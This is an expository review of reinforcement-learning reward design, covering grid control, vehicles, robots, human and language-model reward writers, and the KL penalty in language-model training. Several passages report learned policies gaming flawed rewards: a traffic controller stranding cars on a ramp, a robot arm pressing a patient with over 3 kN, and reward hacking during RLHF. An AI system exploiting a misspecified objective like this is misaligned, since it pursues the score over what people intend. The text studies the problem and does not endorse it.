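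A third site, Mesa del Sol in New Mexico, has a fuel cell and a generator as well as renewable sources. The reward there favoured disconnecting from the grid and penalised unmet demand, but it did not penalise surplus power. The learned controller ran both machines at high power all day with only small changes. *AutoGrid AI* suggests adding a penalty for surplus power. The town would then burn only as much fuel as it needed to run without the grid, though this may still not be what people mean by independence, since the town would rely on fuel.

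### Adding a penalty or replacing the objective

Grid operators face a larger version of the same conflict between cost and supply. In the optimal power flow problem, the operator chooses settings for generators and other equipment that minimise cost while keeping voltages and line loads within limits. Designers usually put the limits into the reward in one of two ways:

- Summation: reward = −cost − penalty for violations, at all times.
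- Replacement: reward = −cost + k if every limit holds, and −penalty otherwise.

The constant k is meant to make an expensive but valid setting score above an invalid one. Suppose a valid setting costs 90, and an invalid one costs 40 and carries a penalty of 20. Under summation, the valid setting scores −90 and the invalid one −60, so the learner breaks the limit. If the penalty is ten times as large, the invalid setting scores −240 and the learner keeps to the limit. Under replacement with k = 100, the valid setting scores 10 and the invalid one −20, so the learner chooses the valid setting. But if k is only 60, the valid setting scores −30, which is below the invalid one.

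Summation therefore lets a policy trade broken limits against money at a set rate. Replacement with a large k allows no such trade, because even the smallest overload removes all credit for low cost. That suits a limit that must never be crossed, but operators can often tolerate a voltage that is slightly too high.

Wolgast and Nieße (2024), in *Learning the Optimal Power Flow*, tested both forms on two problems, with ten training runs for each design. The first was voltage control with five generators, where random settings that kept to the limits also tended to cost less (the correlation between cost and violations was +0.78). The second was economic dispatch, which divides demand among 42 generators. There, settings that kept to the limits tended to cost more (−0.42), so lowering cost conflicted with keeping to the limits.

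Summation with the standard penalty gave the lowest costs and the most violations in both problems. For voltage control, summation with a tenfold penalty had lower costs and fewer violations than replacement with a moderate k. For dispatch, both left about 0.1% of cases invalid, but replacement had clearly lower costs and varied less between runs. Wolgast and Nieße suggest that replacement worked better for dispatch because the learner could gain from cutting costs only after it satisfied the limits.

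The moderate k was the average from 1,000 random trials, so it did not guarantee that valid settings always scored higher. The safer k, based on the worst cost in those trials, gave a stronger guarantee in theory. It led to the fewest violations overall but also the highest costs, and its training was the least reliable. In dispatch, two of its ten runs failed badly, leaving 26% and 69% of cases invalid.

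Wolgast and Nieße measured the cost error only on the cases each policy solved validly. This stops a policy from lowering its cost by ignoring the limits, but it also favours designs that break limits, because a policy that fails the hard cases is judged only on the easier ones.

Wolgast and Nieße (2025), in *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design*, treated the two reward forms as the ends of a continuous range. One parameter set how much the cost still counted after a violation, from fully to not at all. Others set the penalty weight, a bonus for valid states and a fixed deduction for invalid ones. An automatic search tried 100 designs on each of five power-flow problems, varying the reward, the training data and the information given to the learner. The best designs matched or beat the earlier hand-made design on all five problems.

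Raising a penalty until violations stop, as is usually advised, does not always work. In a problem about cutting customers' electricity load, the hand-made design broke the limits too often at all five penalty weights from 0.1 to 0.9. Designs that mixed randomly generated grid states into the training data did much better, and some satisfied the limits in 7% more cases than a conventional solver. The hand-made design failed because the learner had seen too few difficult situations, so changing the weight did not fix it.

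The other result is that subtracting an estimate of the cost the learner cannot control, such as some of the power lost in the lines, improved the trained policies across the five problems. The subtraction lowers every action's cost by the same amount, so it cannot change which action is best. It probably helped because it made the differences the learner could influence larger relative to the total cost.

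Wolgast and Nieße had searched for their reward designs using an older algorithm, DDPG. When they retrained the chosen dispatch design with a newer one, soft actor-critic, they got almost no violations but the highest costs of the four combinations tested. The weights had not changed, so the balance between reducing costs and respecting limits depended partly on the algorithm. This supports Knox and colleagues' warning about tuning a reward to one algorithm.

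### An energy term that counted twice

A designer can also set a weight without realising it by penalising the same thing under two names. Sabaa and Emam (2026), in *Closing the Regenerative-Energy Gap in Learned Path Following*, trained a simulated electric car to follow a curved 52-metre path. The car recovers energy when it brakes, and most of the recoverable energy comes from slowing down at the end.

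Their simpler reward contains these two terms, where u is the acceleration and 2.5 m/s² its maximum:

−0.15 × |u|/2.5 (acceleration penalty)

−0.30 × |u|/2.5 ("energy" penalty)

The two terms are identical except for their weights, so the effective weight on acceleration is 0.45. Sabaa and Emam point this out and add that the "energy" term isn't energy-aware in any physical sense. Because it uses the absolute value of u, it penalizes braking as much as speeding up, and so discourages the braking that recovers energy.

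A rough calculation shows how much the duplicate term could matter. The car acts every 0.1 seconds, so |u|/2.5 adds up to 8/(2.5 × 0.1) = 32 over a stop from 8 m/s, however sharply the car brakes. Ignoring the falling reference speed and driving through the finish at 8 m/s loses about 6 points in penalties for going too fast. With the duplicate term, the effective weight is 0.45 and stopping loses 14.4 points, so driving through scores better. Without it, the weight is 0.15 and stopping loses 4.8 points, so stopping scores slightly better. This calculation leaves out discounting and the option of slowing down partway, but the difference between 14.4 and 6 is large.

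The results fit this explanation. A run counts as complete when the car reaches the end of the path, whatever its speed. A 1,500 kg car that stops from 7 m/s loses about 37 kJ, and the model recovers 65% of that, or 24 kJ, which is what the best learned policy recovers. The policy trained with the duplicate term recovers only 9.3% of the energy it spends on driving. Even if it spent 65 kJ, it would have recovered only 6 kJ, so it probably crossed the finish line still moving fast.

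In the improved reward, the energy term follows the power at the wheels, so it is a penalty while the motor drives the car and a bonus while braking returns energy. Sabaa and Emam also tried giving the policy a preview of the curves and reference speeds up to 30 metres ahead. The table shows the energy recovered as a share of the energy spent on driving.

| Reward | No preview | With preview |
|---|---|---|
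| Duplicate acceleration penalty | 9.3% | 23.1% |
| Signed energy term | 32.7% | 47.9% |

For comparison, a model predictive controller, which recalculates the best plan for the next five seconds at every step, recovered 59.9%. The headline claim that the learned policy closed 76% of the gap to this controller depends on using both the new reward and the preview. The new reward alone closed 46%, and the preview alone closed 27%.

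The 46% gain could have come from removing the duplicate penalty, from adding a term that favours recovering energy, or from both. Testing a third reward, with only the original acceleration penalty of 0.15, would show how much each change contributed. If it did nearly as well as the new reward, most of the gain would have come from correcting the duplicate penalty.

The share of driving energy recovered is also a poor measure of efficiency. Every car that stops recovers roughly the same amount of energy. The predictive controller recovered 24.95 kJ, the best learned policy 23.85 kJ and a simple steering rule 25.24 kJ. They differed mainly in the energy they used for driving, which was 41.69, 49.76 and 57.72 kJ respectively. After subtracting the recovered energy, the learned policy used 54% more than the predictive controller. A driver could raise the share by wasting energy. If the learned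 policy used another 10 kJ to speed up and recovered 6.5 kJ of it, its share would rise from 47.9% to about 51%, but its net consumption would rise by 3.5 kJ.

The reward has another near-duplicate that Sabaa and Emam do not discuss. One term rewards progress along the path, and another, meant to keep the car pointing the right way, rewards speed in the direction of the path. When the car is on the path, the two terms are equal, so their weights of 0.5 and 0.6 act as a single weight of 1.1 on forward speed. This duplication is probably less harmful because the path has a fixed length, so apart from discounting, each term adds up to nearly the same total whether the car drives slowly or fast. The car can, however, avoid the braking penalty by not braking.

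Their test of the training schedule has a related problem. The full schedule begins with easy tasks and gives the energy term a nonzero weight only in the last phase, which all three shorter schedules omit. The policy trained on the full schedule consumed a net 26.89 kJ, against 47.51 to 63.65 kJ for those trained on the shorter schedules. The experiment therefore compares different rewards as well as different schedules, and the reward may account for most of the saving, which Sabaa and Emam attribute to the order of the phases.

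### What a unit of effort costs

Robot designers often penalise the size of every command, hoping that one term will save energy, smooth the motion and protect the motors. In *Learning Energy-Efficient Air-Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain*, Li, Bhimwal and colleagues (2026) rejected this penalty for DoubleBee, a robot that balances on two wheels and has two tilting propellers to help it climb steps. The penalty is the same for half power to the wheels as for half power to the propellers, although the propellers use far more electricity. The propellers also become less efficient as their power increases, with 30% more power giving only about 19% more thrust.

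Li and colleagues instead measured the power drawn at each setting and penalised the estimated energy:

penalty = w × (1 − exp(−E/20))

E is the energy in joules used in one 0.02-second control step, and w is the weight. At w = 4 and the trained policy's average power of 286 watts, the penalty is about 1 point per step. It cannot exceed 4, so each additional joule adds slightly less to the penalty than the one before.

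To find out how the weight of the energy penalty affects the policy, they trained a policy without the penalty and then continued training five copies of it at different weights. The task was to climb steps 6 cm high, equal to the wheels' radius.

| Weight w | Attempts that cleared a step | Energy in attempts that climbed one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.6% | 740 J |
| 4 | 39.8% | 658 J |
| 8 | 11.8% | 505 J |

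Li and colleagues compare energy only among attempts that climbed the same number of steps, because a robot that gives up would otherwise seem efficient. By that measure, the penalty worked as intended. An owner who needs the robot upstairs might prefer to measure the total energy used per successful climb, counting the energy spent on failed attempts. If a failure used as much energy as a success, that figure would be about 1,400 J at w = 0, 1,650 J at w = 4 and 4,300 J at w = 8, so the largest of these penalties would have roughly tripled the energy needed. Failures may use less energy than successes, but on the physical robot, the run that used the most energy was one in which it jammed against a step. It used 1,788 J, about twice the average for a completed climb.

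Average power can be misleading in the same way. A simpler controller that switched between two thrust levels drew less power than the fully learned policy (264 W against 286 W). But it cleared the step less often (28.8% of attempts against 39.8%) and used more energy per completed climb (707 J against 658 J).

The measured power model still omits the motors that tilt the propellers. It also estimates wheel power from the commanded speed, so it doesn't count the extra current drawn by a stuck wheel, which would matter to a designer concerned about a flat battery.

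Two parts of the reward besides energy also had to be designed correctly. The robot earned points at every step for staying upright and supporting its weight, but arriving ended the episode, so a robot that lingered near its goal could score more than one that arrived. Li and colleagues corrected this by adding 9 points for each step remaining at arrival, roughly what the robot earned per step by staying put. For a robot that arrived halfway through a 600-step episode, this came to 2,700 points, compared with a basic arrival bonus of 1,000. They also required the robot to arrive upright and nearly still. Counting every robot that got close enough would have raised the success rate by as much as 6.3 times, mostly by including robots that had fallen over or were still turning.

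### A ratio of 5,000 to 1

The effort penalty for a simulated swimmer looks tiny by comparison. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to traverse convective flows at moderate to high Rayleigh numbers*, trained a small self-propelled particle to cross a chamber of air that is heated from below and cooled from above. The reward at each step is

r = (R × speed towards the target − Q × thrust) / (R + Q)

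and the main experiments use R/Q = 5,000. Xu and colleagues explain that a large ratio helps the swimmer give priority to getting across in turbulent air, while the small penalty still discourages pointless thrust.

It would be easy to conclude that effort hardly counts, but the ratio multiplies quantities in different units. In still air, and ignoring gravity, the particle's steady speed equals its thrust times the Stokes number, St, which measures how slowly the particle adjusts to the air around it. The reward from swimming is then proportional to

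thrust × (R × St − Q)

and swimming pays only if R/Q is greater than 1/St. For the gentlest convection in the study St is 0.00552, which puts the threshold at about 181. For the most violent it is 0.00119, and the threshold is about 840. With a ratio of 100, the best policy in still air would be not to swim at all, even though progress would seem to count a hundred times as much as effort.

At 5,000, the reward for swimming is about 28 times the penalty in the gentlest convection but only six times in the most violent. The same weights therefore penalize effort almost five times as heavily, relative to what it achieves, in the most violent case. Xu and colleagues found that successful crossings used less propulsion energy in stronger convection, and attribute this to new routes that the changed flow opens along rising plumes. The heavier effective penalty could also contribute. One way to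 check would be to adjust R/Q so that the ratio of reward to penalty stays constant.

The reported success rates come from changing the maximum thrust rather than the reward. In gentle convection, the swimmer never succeeds when its maximum thrust is below about its own weight, and nearly always succeeds when it is one and a half times its weight. In the most violent convection, about 30% of attempts succeed with a maximum thrust of three times its weight, and reaching 80% takes at least four times its weight.

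### When a single energy penalty works

The best case for a shared penalty comes from an older paper, *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (2021). Fu, Kumar and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to move at a given speed and penalized the mechanical energy it used, instead of programming a gait with a long list of instructions about which foot to move when. The robot learned different gaits at different speeds, and on flat ground these resembled the gaits of horses and sheep. On rough ground its steps became irregular, as animals' steps do. The policies also worked on a physical robot.

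The same kind of energy penalty made DoubleBee worse at climbing, I think because a robot facing a step uses the least energy by staying at the bottom. The penalty then competes with the task, and the designer has to decide how many failed climbs to accept for a given energy saving. A robot that must keep up a certain speed on flat ground can't save energy by standing still, so it has to find an efficient way of walking. Animals probably settled on their gaits partly for the same reason, which would explain why saving energy leads to natural-looking movement.

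### The same reward with a stronger learner

Most of these experiments change the reward and keep the learner the same. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) instead kept each reward fixed and varied the learner's ability, for example by using larger neural networks or longer training. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated problems (traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game). More capable learners often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true objective.

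One traffic simulation used a flawed reward, the average speed of the cars instead of their average travel time. Small networks learned to drive the cars sensibly. A larger one learned to hold cars back on the entrance ramp so that traffic on the motorway never had to slow down for them. This kept the average speed high, but the cars on the ramp never arrived. In some of the problems studied, this kind of change came suddenly as the learners became more capable, so tests with weaker learners gave little warning of it.

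This limits what any of the newer comparisons can show about a reward in general. The hub's battery controller was trained for only 515 episodes. A learner that was better at maximising the same money reward might have used the battery even less.

### How much a few training runs can establish

Two training runs with the same reward can produce quite different policies if they start from different random numbers, called seeds. Testing one policy many times does not measure this variation.

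| Comparison | Training runs per design | Tests of each design |
|---|---|---|
| Ghione and colleagues, battery rewards | 1 | One set of 330 days |
| Sabaa and Emam, reward and preview | 1 | One starting position |
| Li and colleagues, energy weights | 1 | 2,000 attempts |
| Wolgast and Nieße, automatic search | 3 | Four rounds on held-out grid states |
| Wolgast and Nieße, two reward forms | 10 | 6,720 grid states |

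Li and colleagues' 2,000 attempts come from ten versions of the policy saved near the end of a single training run. Their error margins show how much the policy changed during that period, and they say they did not measure variation between seeds. Sabaa and Emam tested their final car policy from 30 starting positions and trained it with ten seeds, but did not do this for the other three versions in the comparison.

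The two failed dispatch runs illustrate the risk of training too few policies. If a reward leads to a bad failure in one run out of five, a researcher who trains once has an 80% chance of missing it. The chance is 51% with three runs and still 11% with ten. Comparing averages is also difficult, because if two rewards are equally good and a researcher trains three policies with each, there is a one in ten chance that all three policies from one reward beat all three from the other.

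Testing more designs also makes a lucky result more likely. In their automatic search, Wolgast and Nieße tested 15 design decisions on four criteria at the usual 5% threshold, so about three of the 60 tests would look significant by luck alone. To check whether the chosen designs had won by luck, they retrained those for two of the problems with ten seeds and much longer training, then tested them on data the search had never used. With the original algorithm, the chosen designs still beat the hand-made design.

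A single run can prove that a reward allows a certain behaviour, such as gathering local energy into a few hours off the grid. It can't establish how often a behaviour occurs or how large an effect is, so I would treat the 46% for the car's energy term as evidence of the effect's direction, not its size. The effective weight of 0.45 needs no run because it follows from the formula.

Sabaa and Emam use one energy model, with a fixed braking efficiency, both to reward the car and to evaluate it. If the model is wrong, the policy learns to exploit the error and the result counts as a success in the test. More seeds would not fix such an error. Sabaa and Emam recalculated the results with efficiencies of 50% and 80% and found the same ranking of controllers, but they did not retrain the policy with those values.

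Li and colleagues compared their predicted power use with the battery power drawn by the physical robot. The policy drew 275 watts on average, close to the 286 predicted, although the measured figure includes all the robot's electronics and the prediction covers only the wheels and propellers. The robot cleared two 6 cm steps in eight of ten trials, but with so few trials, that result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

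## How people and language models write rewards

Roy notes that most reinforcement-learning research uses benchmarks that come with a reward function, so many researchers have little practice writing one. Those who write their own mostly use trial and error. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, then watched 30 people design a reward. In the survey, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error, as the driving researchers did.

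### Thirty people and a small grid

The participants came from four American research universities. Seventeen were PhD students, seven were advanced undergraduates, five were master's students and one was a postdoctoral researcher. All of them had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each session lasted an hour.

Their task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a grid of 16 or 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. A simulated animal is hungry whenever it did not eat in the previous step. It can eat only if it is at the food and not thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is for the animal to be free of hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Participants had to write a reward that works wherever the food and water are, and they also chose the learning algorithm and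 its settings.

A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table compares the task's own score with the rewards that two participants submitted.

| State | Task score | Participant 25 | Participant 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

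The task score would have worked well as the reward, since every available algorithm could learn from it. But 97% of the participants added shaping, and 16 of the 30 (53%) submitted a reward that failed to encode the task. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each reward directly, so bad luck in training cannot explain these failures. Twenty-five of the rewards worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 when they were in opposite corners.

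Most participants (83%) set the reward values by asking how good each state was. Participant 25 reasoned that being free of thirst is better than being free of hunger, and the best policy for the resulting reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. The learner maximises total reward, so a mildly good state that lasts can add up to more than a very good one that takes effort to reach. Only 30% of participants mentioned this. One of them, Participant 23, warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty could keep the animal at the water, but still submitted a reward that gives 0.5 for that state.

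A reward of 0.5 is too much if the food is far from the water. Staying at the water and drinking earns about 0.5 a step. If the food is three steps away, 73% of trips reach it before thirst sets in, and a successful trip allows about ten steps of eating at 1 point each. Averaged over all trips, including the failed ones and the walks back, that comes to a little over 0.6 a step, so the animal earns more by going to eat. If the food is nine steps away, only 39% of trips succeed and the average drops to about 0.4, so it earns more by staying at the water. This rough calculation agrees with the test by Booth and colleagues, in which the reward worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners and failed when they were in opposite ones.

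Choosing 0.5 therefore assumes that food is near, although the formula has no term for distance. A designer who happens to test the reward with food nearby sees the animal drink, walk over and eat, so she keeps the 0.5. More generally, a designer who adjusts weights until the behaviour looks right is fitting them to everything that produced the behaviour, including the scenes she tested, the algorithm, its settings and the length of training. The formula doesn't record those conditions, so anyone who copies it gets only the weights.

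### Rewards fitted to one algorithm

Booth and colleagues tested how much a reward's success depends on the learner by training Q-learning, one of the simplest reinforcement-learning algorithms, on 5,196 different rewards for the same task. They ranked the rewards by how long the animal went without hunger during training, then changed the discount factor and ranked them again. The rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

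One of these rewards gave 0.1 when the animal was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. With this reward and the same task, the animal spent about 94,000 training steps without hunger when the discount factor was 0.8, but only about 13,000 when it was 0.99. This is probably because losing 1 point per step forever adds up to −100 at 0.99 but only −5 at 0.8, so a learner whose estimates start at zero has to revise them much further at 0.99.

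Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues trained four algorithms on each of 107 rewards that participants had written. For most pairs of algorithms, a reward's rank under one poorly predicted its rank under the other. The exception was PPO and A2C, two related algorithms whose rankings had a modest correlation of 0.25. The plain task score was the best reward for both.

The participants' own choices followed the same pattern. Booth and colleagues examined the 22 people who had tried more than one reward and ended with one that worked in the easy layout. They counted a final reward as overfitted if one of that person's earlier rewards did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. By this test, 15 of the 22 (68%) had overfitted. Participant 20, for example, abandoned a reward that led to 138,092 steps without hunger under one algorithm for one that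 led to 1,031.

I would not put much weight on the exact figure of 68%. "Clearly better" meant a difference of 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes, or four steps per episode. With three algorithms and several earlier rewards to compare, a few comparisons could pass that threshold by chance. Participants also submitted their reward together with an algorithm, and the ten best combinations earned a bonus, so they had no reason to avoid fitting one to the other. But researchers who need one good result for a paper have much the same incentive.

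Booth and colleagues suggest writing two reward functions, one to define the task and one to help the algorithm learn. A designer can then tune the second freely, like any other setting of the algorithm, and still judge every result by the first.

### Language models as reward designers

Language models can now do the trial and error themselves. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark for comparing such systems under the same conditions. Most of them repeat the same loop:

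1. A language model reads a description of the task, usually along with the simulator's code, and writes several reward functions as short programs.
2. The system checks that each program runs, then trains a policy on it.
3. It evaluates the policies with the benchmark's score or, as in *RDA*, with a second model that looks at frames of video.
4. The language model receives the results and revises the most successful reward.

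In one run, the language model wrote eight rewards for training a robot arm to press a button. The best of the resulting policies succeeded in 89% of attempts and the worst in none. The model then received data on how each part of the best policy's reward had changed during training, and rewrote that reward.

The main comparison covers six published methods and 21 robot tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward, and most methods trained 40 policies per search, in five rounds of eight. Each task also has a hand-written reference reward, which the language model was never given.

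Later rounds brought smaller and smaller gains. The researchers think this is because most of the programs are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly tune the coefficients instead of changing the structure. The language model therefore ends up mainly tuning coefficients, as the human participants did.

They also measured the distance between each round's best reward and the reference reward, using a measure that ignores potential-based shaping. On ten tasks with a robot arm, the average distance grew slightly over five rounds for every method tested. It fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task and rose in 10. Overall, a reward's closeness to the reference reward did not predict how well its policy scored.

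The search may therefore be finding weights that suit this learner in this simulator. The study doesn't prove this, because it did not train a different algorithm on the final rewards, and because a reference reward is only one designer's attempt. The designers of these systems have also had trouble predicting what helps. The study tested 30 refinements to the loop, and only four clearly improved results. One of the four was giving the language model a summary of the feedback.

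### What two raters saw

Two of the paper's own authors watched 257 clips of trained policies to check whether high scores meant good behaviour. They rated every clip for completion (whether the robot did the task) and most for naturalness (whether it did the task in the way they expected). Completion ratings followed the benchmark score fairly closely for the robot arm, with a correlation of 0.78, but less closely for robots that assist a patient (0.36) and for HumanoidBench, where a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl (0.26).

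Nine of the 67 HumanoidBench policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some of the robots flailed. To rule out an accident of training, the researchers programmed two strange policies by hand. One makes the robot hop while facing backwards, and the other makes it rock in place. Both scored about as well as the trained policies, so the fault is in the reference reward. Its walking version multiplies scores for upright posture, forward speed and gentle control, none of which measures how the legs move.

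The language model did not write that formula, but on HumanoidBench, five of the eight methods in the full comparison used it to choose each round's winner. The assumption that anything upright and moving at the right speed is walking could therefore influence the search even though the language model was never given it.

In another task, a robot arm scratches a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. It scored poorly on the benchmark's separate reward for human preferences.

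Both raters knew the purpose of the study but not which method had produced each clip. Their ratings correlated more strongly for completion (0.83 over 24 clips) than for naturalness (0.54 over 17 clips), but the samples are small and the margins of error overlap. They gave identical scores more often for naturalness (53% of clips) than for completion (42%). On HumanoidBench, they hardly disagreed about naturalness, since 70 of the 73 ratings were the lowest possible. I think two raters are enough to show that a high-scoring policy can look badly wrong, but it would take a wider group to judge how common this is.

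Replacing the human raters with a vision-language model would not solve the problem. On the policies with the highest benchmark scores, the model's completion ratings differed from the score by an average of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. A search that relies on such ratings gets worse guidance as its policies improve.

### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

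Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a check that does not require training a policy on the reward. A person looks at pairs of behaviours and chooses the better one in each. The designer then works out which one has the higher return under the reward. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the two sets of answers agree:

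σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs in the same order under the reward and in the person's judgement, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y is the number that tie only in the person's judgement. The result runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

Suppose a driving reward gives a return of 10 for arriving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A fourth option is a drive with a 90% chance of arriving safely and a 10% chance of crashing, for an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward ranks this drive above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The reward's ranking matches theirs on the other five of the six pairs of options, so σ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. This calculation turns Knox and colleagues' test of crash risk into a score.

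Some harmless changes to a reward leave the coefficient the same. The designer can multiply the reward by a positive number. In tasks without a fixed end, she can also add a potential-based term, provided the behaviours in each pair have the same starting conditions.

I think counting every pair equally is a weakness. If the designer adds four more behaviours to the driving example and the reward ranks them all correctly, σ rises to 26 of 28 pairs, or 0.93, even though a one in ten chance of a crash is still acceptable under the reward.

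### Two user studies

The 2025 study used Hungry Thirsty again. Its 11 practitioners chose between two rewards at a time instead of writing their own, trying to match an expert's ranking of 12 behaviours. When they saw only the rewards, they picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and to 95% when they saw both the coefficient and a chart of the two rankings. Their average mental workload rating fell from 3.19 to below 2 on a seven-point scale.

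The improvement is large, but the test was favourable. Muslimani and colleagues generated the "expert" ranking from the task score and then judged the chosen rewards by the same score, so a participant could do well by picking whichever reward had the higher coefficient.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave another 11 practitioners a harder task: tuning eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. One of the researchers acted as the expert and compared 148 pairs of clips. All participants could see the return of each clip in a sample of these pairs, and six also saw the coefficient after every change.

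Policies trained on the rewards from those six landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), but it depends on very few people. In the group of five, the published mean of 20% and standard error of 20 points are possible only if one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four almost never did. The simulation's default reward succeeded in every attempt, so even with the coefficient, participants did considerably worse than the original designers.

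Adjusting the weights was also slow. Participants made an average of 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore wrote a program that chooses the weights by maximising a smoothed version of the coefficient. The program reached a success rate of 70% using the same 148 comparisons.

### Objectives missing from the ranking

A coefficient of 1 means only that the reward agrees with one person's ranking of one set of behaviours. If every clip of the shuttle bus shows a run with passengers aboard, the shared effort penalty can score 1 even though it is twice what it should be at night. Muslimani and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend comparing very different behaviours. They found that 12 behaviours gave nearly the same results as 1,200 in Hungry Thirsty. Both sets came from the same sampling method, so this does not show that 12 would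 be enough to reveal an error that occurs only in cases the method never produces.

The person may also leave out an objective, most obviously one that a video does not show. A viewer who watches a robot arm scratch a patient can't see whether it presses with 3 newtons or 3,000. If the viewer ranks clips of the two equally, a reward that ignores force still fits that ranking, even though the patient would rank them very differently.

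Even a careful ranking can use one thing as a proxy for another, and a reward learned from that ranking can reproduce the assumption. Muslimani and colleagues wanted to train an aggressive driver in a racing game. They ranked races with more collisions and more trips off the track as more aggressive, expecting such driving to bring more attempts to overtake. The program learned a collision penalty close to zero, compared with a default weight of 0.5. The resulting cars hit other cars and left the track more often than cars trained with the default reward, but they did not make significantly more attempts to overtake or finish in better positions.

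However, people can recognise problems that they didn't think to list. A designer who forgets to write a collision penalty will probably still rank a crash last when she sees one. If the reward has no term that can separate the crash from the other clips, no choice of weights will bring the coefficient to 1, and the persistent disagreement suggests that something is missing. This is the most promising way to use the coefficient to find hidden assumptions, but neither user study tested it. The rewards in Hungry Thirsty could already express the task, and the Lunar Lander study assumes that its eight features are enough to capture what the expert wants. A better test would be to give the expert an objective that none of the features measures, and see whether designers respond to the low score by adding a term or keep adjusting the weights.

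## Shared penalties and unstated objectives in language-model training

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. The model is the policy, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word) to its answer. The reward usually comes at the end, from either a program that checks the answer or a reward model. A reward model is a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. Developers often add penalties to the reward. The oldest of these penalties has always served several objectives at once.

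### The KL penalty

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a positive or vividly descriptive style. People compared continuations, a reward model r learned from their choices, and the full reward was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. ρ(y|x) is the probability of that answer before this training, and π(y|x) is its probability now. An answer that has become ten times as likely loses 2.3β of reward. The average of log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) over the model's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point.

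Ziegler and colleagues write that the penalty term encourages varied answers and keeps the model close to the kind of text for which the reward model's scores are valid. People judged only the style, so the designers also relied on the penalty to keep the stories coherent and on topic. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) lists similar purposes in current practice: stable training, fluent text and less reward hacking.

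An identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the penalty into two parts:

−KL = entropy of the model's answers + their average log-probability under the original model

The KL penalty combines a reward for entropy, which is high when a model spreads its answers widely, with a reward for text that the original model was likely to write. Since the coefficient β multiplies both, a designer can't increase the reward for variety without also increasing the reward for familiar text. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that rewarding entropy alone failed to prevent reward hacking, while training with a KL penalty stayed stable. The protection therefore seems to come from staying near the original model rather than from variety.

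The best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the original model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%, and the reward is 0 for A and 1 for B.

| β | Share of answer B under the best policy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% |

A β of 1 prevents most of the possible improvement if B really is the better answer, and most of the damage if B is gibberish that the reward model overrates. The formula gives the same result in both cases because it contains only the reward and the original probabilities. It treats the original model's habits as worth keeping, even the bad ones. The best policy under the formula still gives some probability to every answer the original model could produce, including harmful ones.

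Even β, the weight on the KL penalty, is not always a deliberate choice. Ziegler and colleagues found that training runs with the same β could end up at very different distances from the original model. In some experiments, they therefore set a target distance and adjusted β by up to 2% at each update to reach it. In course slides, Lambert describes a return to a small fixed β or, in many recipes for reasoning models, no KL penalty.

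### What developers gained and lost by removing it

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and developers often train them on maths and coding problems whose answers a program can check. With no reward model to protect, the KL penalty seems to have lost one of its main purposes. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce an early reasoning model, lists five projects that dropped the penalty and still got strong results, and two that kept it and reported substantial improvements.

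The clearest benefit of removing the penalty is that the model can move further from its reference version. In tests for the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a penalty with β = 0.001 pulled the model back towards its reference version during the second stage of training, and its score on a mathematics competition then improved little. The developers set β to zero for the models they released.

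The KL penalty can also act as a hidden length penalty. The formula in *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) sums the penalty over every token, so an answer twice as long incurs twice the penalty if it departs from the original model at the same rate per token. This may partly explain why the penalty significantly restricted the growth of answers in one project described in the survey. Dividing the sum by the answer's length avoids the effect.

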